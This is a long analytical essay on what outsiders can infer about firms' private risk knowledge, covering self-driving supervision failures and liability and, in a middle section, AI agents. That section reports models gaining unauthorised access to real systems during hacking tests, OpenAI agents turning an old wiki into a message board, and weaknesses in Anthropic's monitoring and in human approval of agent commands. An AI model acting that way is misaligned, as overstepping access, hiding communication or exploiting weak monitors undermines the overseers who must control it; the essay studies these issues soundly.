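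Neither account says how many volunteers there were, how much of the time they looked away, or how the same people behaved in ordinary cars. Still, people who have signed a promise and know their employer is filming them should be more careful than paying customers, so their inattention suggests that customers would be inattentive too. This inference is weaker if Google employees trust Google's software more than the public would, as they may.

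The trial also tested only one kind of supervision, in which drivers promised to pay attention. The team considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but the 2015 account describes no test of them. The recordings therefore don't show whether an alarm that tracked the driver's eyes would have worked well enough. Google interpreted them as a reason to abandon supervised driving, but another firm could have responded to the same recordings by adding such an alarm. The 2015 account supports the decision with a government study in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to regain control, but that study came out in August 2015, about two years after the decision.

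### What outsiders could have inferred

In 2014, Google unveiled a prototype designed to have no steering wheel or pedals. It chose this design because it had lost confidence in people, but outsiders did not know the reason for roughly the first two years. The obvious interpretation to them was that Google had great confidence in its software.

In the decision model, the recordings raised the firm's estimate of r_s, the crash rate with a supervisor, and left its estimate of r_u, the rate without one, unchanged. Suppose a firm that pays for all harm (s = 1) discovers that r_s is 0.4 per million miles rather than 0.2. With the same invented figures as before, its threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so it will now accept a crash rate without a supervisor that it would previously have rejected, even though its software is no better. An outsider who took the prototype as a sign of how good the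 software was would have been mistaken, because the firm had changed its estimate of r_s, not r_u.

There were also other possible explanations for the prototype. Google had no existing range of cars to which it could add a driver-assistance feature, and it wanted to serve people who can't drive. Its decision not to sell a supervised motorway system may have been more informative. A company with a working system and moderate confidence in it would normally sell it with the driver in charge, as Tesla later did. Passing up that revenue suggests that something was wrong with the supervised product, though it doesn't reveal what.

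Google published safety data in these years, but the data did not capture inattention that caused no crash. Its monthly report for May 2015, Google (2015), listed past crashes, including one in December 2012 involving a Lexus in manual mode on Highway 101. A volunteer who looked for a laptop at 65 mph without hitting anything would not appear in that list. In January 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that Google's test drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times. The company's simulations indicated that the driver had prevented a collision in 13 of these cases, and that the software would have been at fault in ten. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably have concluded that human supervision worked well. It apparently did for trained test drivers, but Google had learned that it did not for volunteers.

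The company first described the volunteers' behaviour in October 2015, mentioning the laptop but not the nap. The following month, Korosec (2015) reported the main finding halfway through *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, an article about Halloween costumes. Any rival could have known it from then on.

Waymo released the recordings two years later, when it was running a pilot service in Phoenix and arguing publicly against handing control back and forth between car and driver. The recordings made its product look better than its rivals'. That doesn't make them misleading, but Waymo chose which evidence to release as well as when. If it had run another trial in which alarms kept drivers attentive, it would have had little reason to show that trial at a press event.

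### What Tesla knew about inattentive drivers

Tesla released Autopilot, its supervised motorway system, in October 2015, the same month Google described its trial. Tesla's managers could therefore read about Google's volunteers while their own customers were starting to use a similar feature.

Tesla's executives had their own evidence that drivers using Autopilot could stop paying attention. In March 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, emailed the head of the Autopilot programme to say that he had driven past his exits while using it because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Reuters reported the email in 2024, citing documents from a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a motorway barrier in 2018. In May 2018, Elon Musk told investors that serious accidents with Autopilot almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent.

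That same month, Tim Higgins reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Tesla's engineers had considered adding eye-tracking cameras and more steering-wheel sensors. By his account, executives including Musk rejected the idea, partly because of cost and partly for fear that the devices would be ineffective or annoy drivers. Musk replied that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it didn't work well, not because of cost. Both accounts imply that Tesla knew driver inattention was a problem and decided against one possible remedy.

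In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the US National Transportation Safety Board also asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. In 2020, the board complained that Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied. Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention in 2021.

Tesla therefore probably knew Google's basic finding but weighed it differently. Musk has long argued that Autopilot makes driving safer overall, and someone who believes this can accept that some drivers will stop watching. Tesla also had less to lose from their inattention, since it expected drivers and their insurers to pay for most crashes. In the model, a firm in that position barely changes its behaviour when it learns its customers supervise badly.

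But Tesla may well have lacked evidence as detailed as Google's. Its early Autopilot cars sensed force on the steering wheel but couldn't detect where the driver was looking. The company could know from crashes and its own president's email that some drivers were inattentive, without knowing how common this was. The gap was partly Tesla's own choice, because it didn't equip those cars with cameras to record drivers.

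The email is also limited evidence of what the company knew. Plaintiffs' lawyers search a company's files for the most damaging items, so one frank message shows that a senior manager recognised the problem, but not that the whole company had studied it.

### Uber and Cruise

Uber had cameras in its self-driving test cars, but its managers rarely reviewed the recordings. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars, a Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee supervising the car from the driver's seat had been looking at her phone. In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

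In late 2017, Uber cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. The second person's main task had been to label events for the engineers, and Uber decided that the driver could do this alone. The NTSB concluded that Uber could check afterwards how its operators had behaved but seldom did so, and that removing the second operator worsened the effects of this poor oversight.

Uber's test results were poor when it halved the staff in each car, though to an outsider the change might have looked like growing confidence based on good results. The *New York Times* reported shortly after the crash that Uber's cars were having trouble meeting a target of 13 miles between human interventions. In December of that year, *The Information* reported that Robbie Miller, a manager, had emailed executives and lawyers several days before Herzberg's death to warn that the cars were often in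 accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained.

Uber thus had much of the evidence it needed, in recordings that hardly anyone watched and in the knowledge of a manager who couldn't change the programme by himself. The premise that firms know how risky their systems are fails here because the people who set the number of operators either hadn't seen this evidence or hadn't acted on it. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and began monitoring their attention as they drove.

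Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was bolder. In August 2023, California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That November, Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that internal documents showed concern about how well Cruise's cars recognised children and whether they took enough care around them. Cruise replied that it had estimated the risk of a collision with a child at one in every 300 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about five million miles, so the estimate must have rested largely on simulation and judgement. Cruise had private evidence of a weakness but interpreted it in a way that allowed the company to keep operating.

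Cruise didn't foresee the failure that ended its service. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. When Cruise recalled its cars the following month, it estimated that a similar crash could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A firm would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such crashes in five million miles, so it would probably have had no warning from its driving record.

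Cruise then withheld what it knew from regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives played the video, relying on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to federal regulators. In 2024, it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

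California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. For the three weeks before that, Cruise knew something important that it had not made public, and anyone who took its driverless cars as a sign of safety would have been judging without that information.

### What reviewers saw at Anthropic

Outsiders depend much more on what companies tell them about AI agents than about robotaxis. People can see a robotaxi make a mistake on a public street, but an agent makes its mistakes inside a computer, often the developer's own.

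Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, relies partly on the models' limits and partly on the company's monitoring of how its own staff use them. Anthropic showed a fuller, internal version of the report to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

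That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

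Because the reviewers could compare the two versions, their review shows unusually directly what private information can change. It lowered their opinion of one safeguard, the monitoring, but they still thought the risk was low. A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about the risk while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter once models became more capable, because the main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer hold and safety would depend more on the monitoring.

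The public version also contained evidence of weak monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its topics a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Even so, the withheld examples were enough to change specialists' view.

Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight. They worked only from an internal report by Anthropic's staff, not from the underlying records. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. If a firm uses such a veto, the public may never learn that a review existed.

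METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Firms may therefore withhold evidence about risk even when they are not trying to hide the risk.

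Even with full access, researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what much of the redacted evidence meant, because it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR had read the private report and seen extensive unpublished data by then, so this disagreement probably comes more from interpretation than from private information.

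A company can also be mistaken about what its own records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and its managers sincerely believed there were only three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering records that METR, an outside organisation, had requested. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

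In other cases, a company may know about an incident and not disclose it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public. Until then, nobody outside the company could have considered the incident when deciding how closely to supervise its agents.

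Disclosure would help with cases like these, but even if an AI company published everything, readers would still disagree about what to measure and what the results showed. A carmaker's crash records, by contrast, are data that any statistician could use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. She argues that the evidence should be public because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

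### What departures show about what insiders know

Employees can see evidence that their company never shows reviewers, so a resignation over safety may look like a sign of what that evidence shows. Anthropic and OpenAI both had prominent departures in autumn 2026.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, during his three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon wrote that researchers saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

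These charges are serious, but none is a hidden fact about a product. As head of alignment research, Hubinger presumably sees at least as much of the safety evidence as Coxon did, yet he stayed. The two men seem to disagree more about what a person should do than about the facts. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction also covers the next decade, so it mostly concerns systems that don't yet exist.

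David Robinson worked on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A person in that job sees the drafts as well as the published versions, so he was well placed to know what OpenAI left out. Yet his argument in *The Atlantic* was mostly about a policy that OpenAI openly defends, which is to release products and fix problems as they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this policy "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing with the systems' capabilities. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

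The number of people who leave may be more informative than any one departure. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers, and in an ordinary year each has a 0.2% chance of resigning in public over safety. If they had seen alarming private evidence, the chance would be 1% each. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently.) The chance of at least one public resignation is 63% in an ordinary year and 99% in an alarming one, so a resignation is only about 1.6 times as likely in an alarming year. Learning that exactly one person had resigned would be reassuring, because an alarming year would usually produce about five resignations.

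Researchers talk to one another, and some leave without explaining why. Those who do speak may be unable to say what they know. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though nobody has reported a connection with Robinson's departure. Employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may keep to general criticism even if they know something specific. Coxon and Robinson revealed no hidden facts in their statements, but this is only weak evidence that there were none.

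A resignation is stronger evidence when it includes a claim that others can check, or when the company's own behaviour supports it. Robinson's complaint about haste has some support from company behaviour. Cotra reports that in September, after a series of incidents with misbehaving models, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) to improve safety.

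## Whether requiring human supervision is the cautious choice

Whether requiring human supervision is the cautious choice depends on how many of a system's errors the supervisor catches. Google gave up on supervised driving after its own volunteers stopped watching the road, and came to see a car with no human driver as the safer plan. People who infer a firm's beliefs from its product usually assume the opposite, that more supervision means more caution.

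### Two views of the supervisor

Many people see the supervisor as a second safeguard. Software and people fail in different ways, and a driver may notice an overturned lorry that the software has failed to recognise, so it seems safer to have both. Others think the supervisor catches few errors but makes the system look safer than it is. On this view, the firm releases the software too early, and regulators and customers accept it, because somebody is supposedly watching.

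Suppose the software makes e errors per million miles that would each cause a serious crash if nobody stepped in, and the supervisor catches a share c of them. The crash rate is e without a supervisor and e × (1 − c) with one. If the software is the same in both cases, even a poor supervisor helps a little, unless he causes crashes of his own by stepping in wrongly. Supervision does harm when it leads a firm to release worse software. Say a firm would remove the supervisor only once e had fallen to 0.4, but would sell a supervised version at e = 2. The supervised car is then safer only if drivers catch more than 80% of the errors. If they catch 90%, it has 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, and if they catch half, it has 1.0. (These numbers are invented.)

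The same product can therefore imply opposite beliefs about the software, depending on what the firm thinks of people.

| The firm's choice | If it thinks people catch most errors | If it thinks people catch few errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the supervisor | It doubts the software and relies on the person to make up the difference | It either trusts the software already or accepts the crashes, perhaps because someone else pays for them |
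| Removes the supervisor | It trusts the software enough to give up a safeguard that works | It may have only modest trust in the software, since it gives up little |

Removing a supervisor who catches 90% of errors makes crashes ten times as frequent, while removing one who catches 14% raises the crash rate by only about a sixth.

### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in factories and on flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to monitor the automated system and handle whatever they couldn't automate.

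Monitoring is the first part of human supervision to fail. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

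Experience makes this worse. If a car needs its driver to intervene once in 10,000 miles, a driver who covers 1,000 miles in the first month has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures that month, which suggests to the driver that watching is unnecessary. People pay less attention when they watch a system that seldom fails, a decline known as automation complacency.

A supervisor who does notice a failure then has to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had the chance to do this. His skills have also faded from lack of use, although handling a failure requires him to be more skilled than average.

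Bainbridge advises that a system should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice is not to build the plant. A failure in a car on a motorway can do its damage within seconds, and the driver has had none of the simulator practice that Bainbridge recommends for operators.

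Better software can make a supervised system more dangerous if drivers pay less attention as it improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that early software makes ten serious errors per million miles, and drivers, who often see it go wrong, catch 95% of them. That leaves 0.5 crashes. An improved version makes one error per million miles, but drivers have relaxed and catch only 40%, which leaves 0.6. A later version that makes 0.1 errors is safer than either, even if nobody is watching. A firm might therefore consider supervision sensible for poor software and useless for very good software, and worry most about software in between.

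### Five seconds in San Antonio

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a failure of human supervision. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on a Texas motorway using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The car ahead swerved around a Honda that had stopped in the lane, but the Ford hit the Honda without braking and killed its driver.

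The Ford travelled about 167 metres in the last five seconds. During that time, its driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the central screen for the rest. A camera was tracking his eyes and would have triggered an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but each glance at the road reset the timer, so the system classified him as attentive. It had already warned him twice in the previous half minute.

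The driver was also the only real safeguard against this hazard. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because the company feared false alarms and sudden braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the separate emergency brakes to react in such conditions. In the formula, e was high for stopped cars at night, and a great deal depended on c.

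The NTSB report covers a second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, in which a driver using BlueCruise killed two people. She had been drinking and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the final five seconds, although she was probably using her phone. Investigators put a test driver in the same position and found that when the driver looked at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system counted this as looking at the road.

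Investigators chose these two crashes because people had died, so they can't show how often supervision fails. The NTSB distinguishes between two kinds of failure, and a camera that tracks drivers' eyes can miss both. Drivers' minds may wander because too little is happening, as Bainbridge's operators' minds did, or drivers may decide to do something else.

### How drivers behave over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on two studies that measured drivers' attention in more ordinary use. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports both studies.

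In one of them, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks, and researchers compared their behaviour on motorways with the Level 2 system on and off. Software updates during the project split the volunteers into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often when the system was on. Two of the groups also became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were already distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. Drivers may switch the system on when traffic is light, which could explain some of the difference between driving with it on and off.

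In the other study, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. It gave 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, and in about half of them the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, while the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car and how to silence its warnings by nudging the wheel. They also looked away from the road for more of the time around each warning.

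Like the operators who filled in logs, the drivers had learned to do what the system measured. An engineer who saw only the fall in escalations might mistake it for growing attentiveness. IIHS accepts that the effect on safety is hard to judge, because the lapses became shorter. Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). But the San Antonio driver's last glances at his screen were all shorter than that.

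Both studies were small and used cars that are now old. They also measured behaviour, and a distracted driver might still look up in time.

### What crash rates show

IIHS (2024) summarised two studies of whether supervised automation reduces crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. In the one that used insurance claims, Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction, and BMW's Level 2 system brought no significant further reduction either.

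Claims data include many minor bumps on slow roads, where few drivers would have the system on, so they could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police records from 17 states and looked only at the kinds of crash that these systems might prevent. According to the abstract of her paper, *Convenience or safety system?*, this time Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways and similar roads than Rogues with emergency braking alone.

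Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT, and still found a 43% reduction. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the reduction. Headlights are one likely cause, since Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the reduction was largest in the dark. For the BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

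These studies give little support to the claim that a person and a machine together drive more safely than a person with emergency braking. But they don't show that supervision fails, because they compare supervised cars with cars that people drive themselves, not with the same cars unsupervised. A 2018 Rogue could not drive itself through a town or deal with much of what happens on a motorway. If Rogues with ProPILOT crashed no more than other Rogues, their drivers must have corrected most of the system's errors. Early systems needed correction so often that drivers could not ignore them for long. This fits the complacency argument that supervision works well against frequent errors and badly against rare ones.

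The records don't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, so they are limited evidence that it either raises or lowers risk. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles, doubling the crash rate in those miles would raise the overall rate by only 10%. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so a car without a human supervisor is not necessarily the less cautious product.

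### The study with 1,053 testers

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 measured c more directly for AI agents. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

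The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while an automated check given the same commands stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that a person would add little as a second safeguard behind the automated check. The check let 116 of the commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If the testers had stopped these 116 at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 17. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but it suggests that the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. That would weaken the case for a second safeguard, which depends on the two missing different ones.

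The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and they saw a dangerous command in every session, presumably far more often than in real work. Both should have made them more alert than an ordinary user. Each tester contributed a single success or failure because each session had only one planted command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points. Some of the decline could reflect which testers were still working after 50 prompts, or how fast they were clicking by then.

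Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers' carelessness would have to explain a very large gap. Even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half.

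Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

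Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive. It looks worrying only alongside the experiment, in which people approved most of the commands they should have refused. Many users also stop supervising altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

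### Forms of supervision that hold attention

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but users who reject that many must be reading at least some of them. Claude Code presents a plan once per task, while the user is still thinking about what they want. Permission prompts interrupt the user later, often about a technical detail, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

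Interviews with developers show a similar pattern. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced users of coding agents how they kept the agents under control. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on setting limits beforehand, drafting a plan with the agent, breaking the job into small pieces and reviewing the finished code. One developer wrote the central part of the code himself when the agent repeatedly failed to do what he intended.

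While planning, the developer makes decisions and so builds the understanding of the task that Bainbridge's operators had to come in early to get. Reviewing afterwards is harder. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they struggled to understand code they hadn't written and had to review everything again after each correction. Their shortcuts included checking the plan instead of the code, treating passed tests as proof, skimming, and trusting the agent most in areas they knew least about. The last shortcut is especially troubling because it removes the safeguard where the person is least likely to spot a mistake.

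Supervision also varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Developers now leave agents running for hours, which makes watching them live even less practical and leaves more to review at the end.

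Letting drivers share the steering may also help keep them engaged. Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while others stop steering. In an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, drivers whose systems allowed corrections were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. However, the drivers reported their own behavior, and people who like to steer may choose cars that allow corrections.

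Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic about the long run. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that oversight "degrades the overseer", because people who hand work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. If so, planning will hold a developer's attention but may not preserve their judgement. The proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, rotating supervisors, and practice to maintain skills. All of these take time, which customers buy an agent to save.

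### Safeguard or moral crumple zone

A person who can't prevent much harm may still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly blame someone who had little control over what an automated system did. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in a description of Elish's work that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. This can happen by accident, so putting a supervisor in this position doesn't prove that the firm wanted a scapegoat.

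The San Antonio driver only partly fits the idea. He had working brakes and had ignored two warnings, and the driver ahead had avoided the Honda. But he was supervising a car that would not slow down for a stopped vehicle at that speed, a limit not specifically stated in the manual. The NTSB put his inattention first in its finding of probable cause and listed the system's limits as a contributing factor.

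To tell a real safeguard from a moral crumple zone, an outsider would want to know how much time and information the supervisor has when the system fails. The supervisor is a safeguard only if an alert person with ordinary skill could have prevented the harm. Even then, the outsider would need to know how often real supervisors do prevent such harm, both on the first day and after weeks of use. The most direct test is to plant harmless faults, as Anthropic did. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it, but a test needs only an occasional fault, and for cars it could take place in a simulator.

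It also matters whether safeguards measure the supervisor's attention or something easier to detect. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 Level 2 systems, one as "acceptable", two as "marginal" and the rest as "poor", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). Ford's BlueCruise was rated poor even though it met all the requirements for the timing of attention reminders, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-testing programme, now also requires cars to detect drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds in any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system built to that standard should have detected this.

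A company that relies on supervision for safety has every reason to find out when supervision fails, so how closely it tracks crashes is also evidence of how cautious it is. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. The data its cars sent back did not include whether an airbag had gone off. No law required Ford to collect more data, and a system to collect it would have cost money, so this may have been mere neglect. But a firm that hears about fatal crashes this way can't have a good estimate of how well its customers supervise.

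## Liability: who pays when the system fails

A firm that pays for the crashes its customers fail to prevent has more reason to find out how well they supervise the system. Its liability exposure is the share of the cost of harm it expects to pay itself. The law determines whom a victim can sue. A contract can decide whether the firm or its customer pays for a loss, but it doesn't bind a pedestrian who never signed it. A firm can also promise to pay for harm when neither the law nor a contract clearly requires it to.

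### From driver to maker

The SAE levels are engineering categories and have no legal force of their own. At Level 2, the driver has the same duties in traffic as in a car without automation. A victim normally claims against the driver, whose insurer pays. The victim can also sue the maker, but usually has to show that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause the crash.

At Level 3, a driver who answers email while the system is in charge is doing what the law allows, so it is hard to call him careless. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. But in Germany, where most Level 3 driving in Europe takes place, road traffic law makes the car's registered keeper liable to the victim regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer by showing that the system was defective.

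In 2022 Mercedes told reporters that it would accept legal responsibility for the car while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was engaged. A driver who ignored a request to take over could still be at fault. But the promise helps customers and their insurers, who would otherwise have to prove a fault in software they can't inspect.

At Level 4, there is no driver to share the blame. Waymo developed the software and runs the service, so a victim has one obvious company to sue, but may still have to show that the software drove badly. In Fortune (2020), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith expected courts to ask first whether the system had performed as well as a competent human driver. They might apply that test to the system's overall record rather than to the crash itself. A robotaxi that crashes much less often than people do will sometimes make a mistake that no person would make, and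 the victim of that mistake could lose if the court judged the overall record. Even a company whose cars have no drivers may therefore pay for only part of the harm they cause.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. The car kept steering and displayed a warning that it would not brake.

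McGee dropped his phone during a call to an airline, bent down to find it, and drove through a stop sign at a T-junction, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

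The evidence that McGee was to blame was strong. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking. He also accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign. Both sides agreed that a driver doing that job could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

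The same order sets out the case against Tesla. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, including on McGee's two-lane county road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. In the three months he had owned it, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. He had already had one strikeout on that trip and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems had recorded all this, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

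Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and sent the case to a jury. McGee had testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, so jurors could reasonably conclude that Autopilot's design had made him complacent.

Tesla had some reason for confidence, because in October 2023 it had won the first American trial over a death allegedly linked to Autopilot. It was the company's second Autopilot trial win that year, Carrier Management (2023) reported. But the driver in that case had been drinking, as Marquette University Law School points out, and the victims in Benavides were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on Autopilot.

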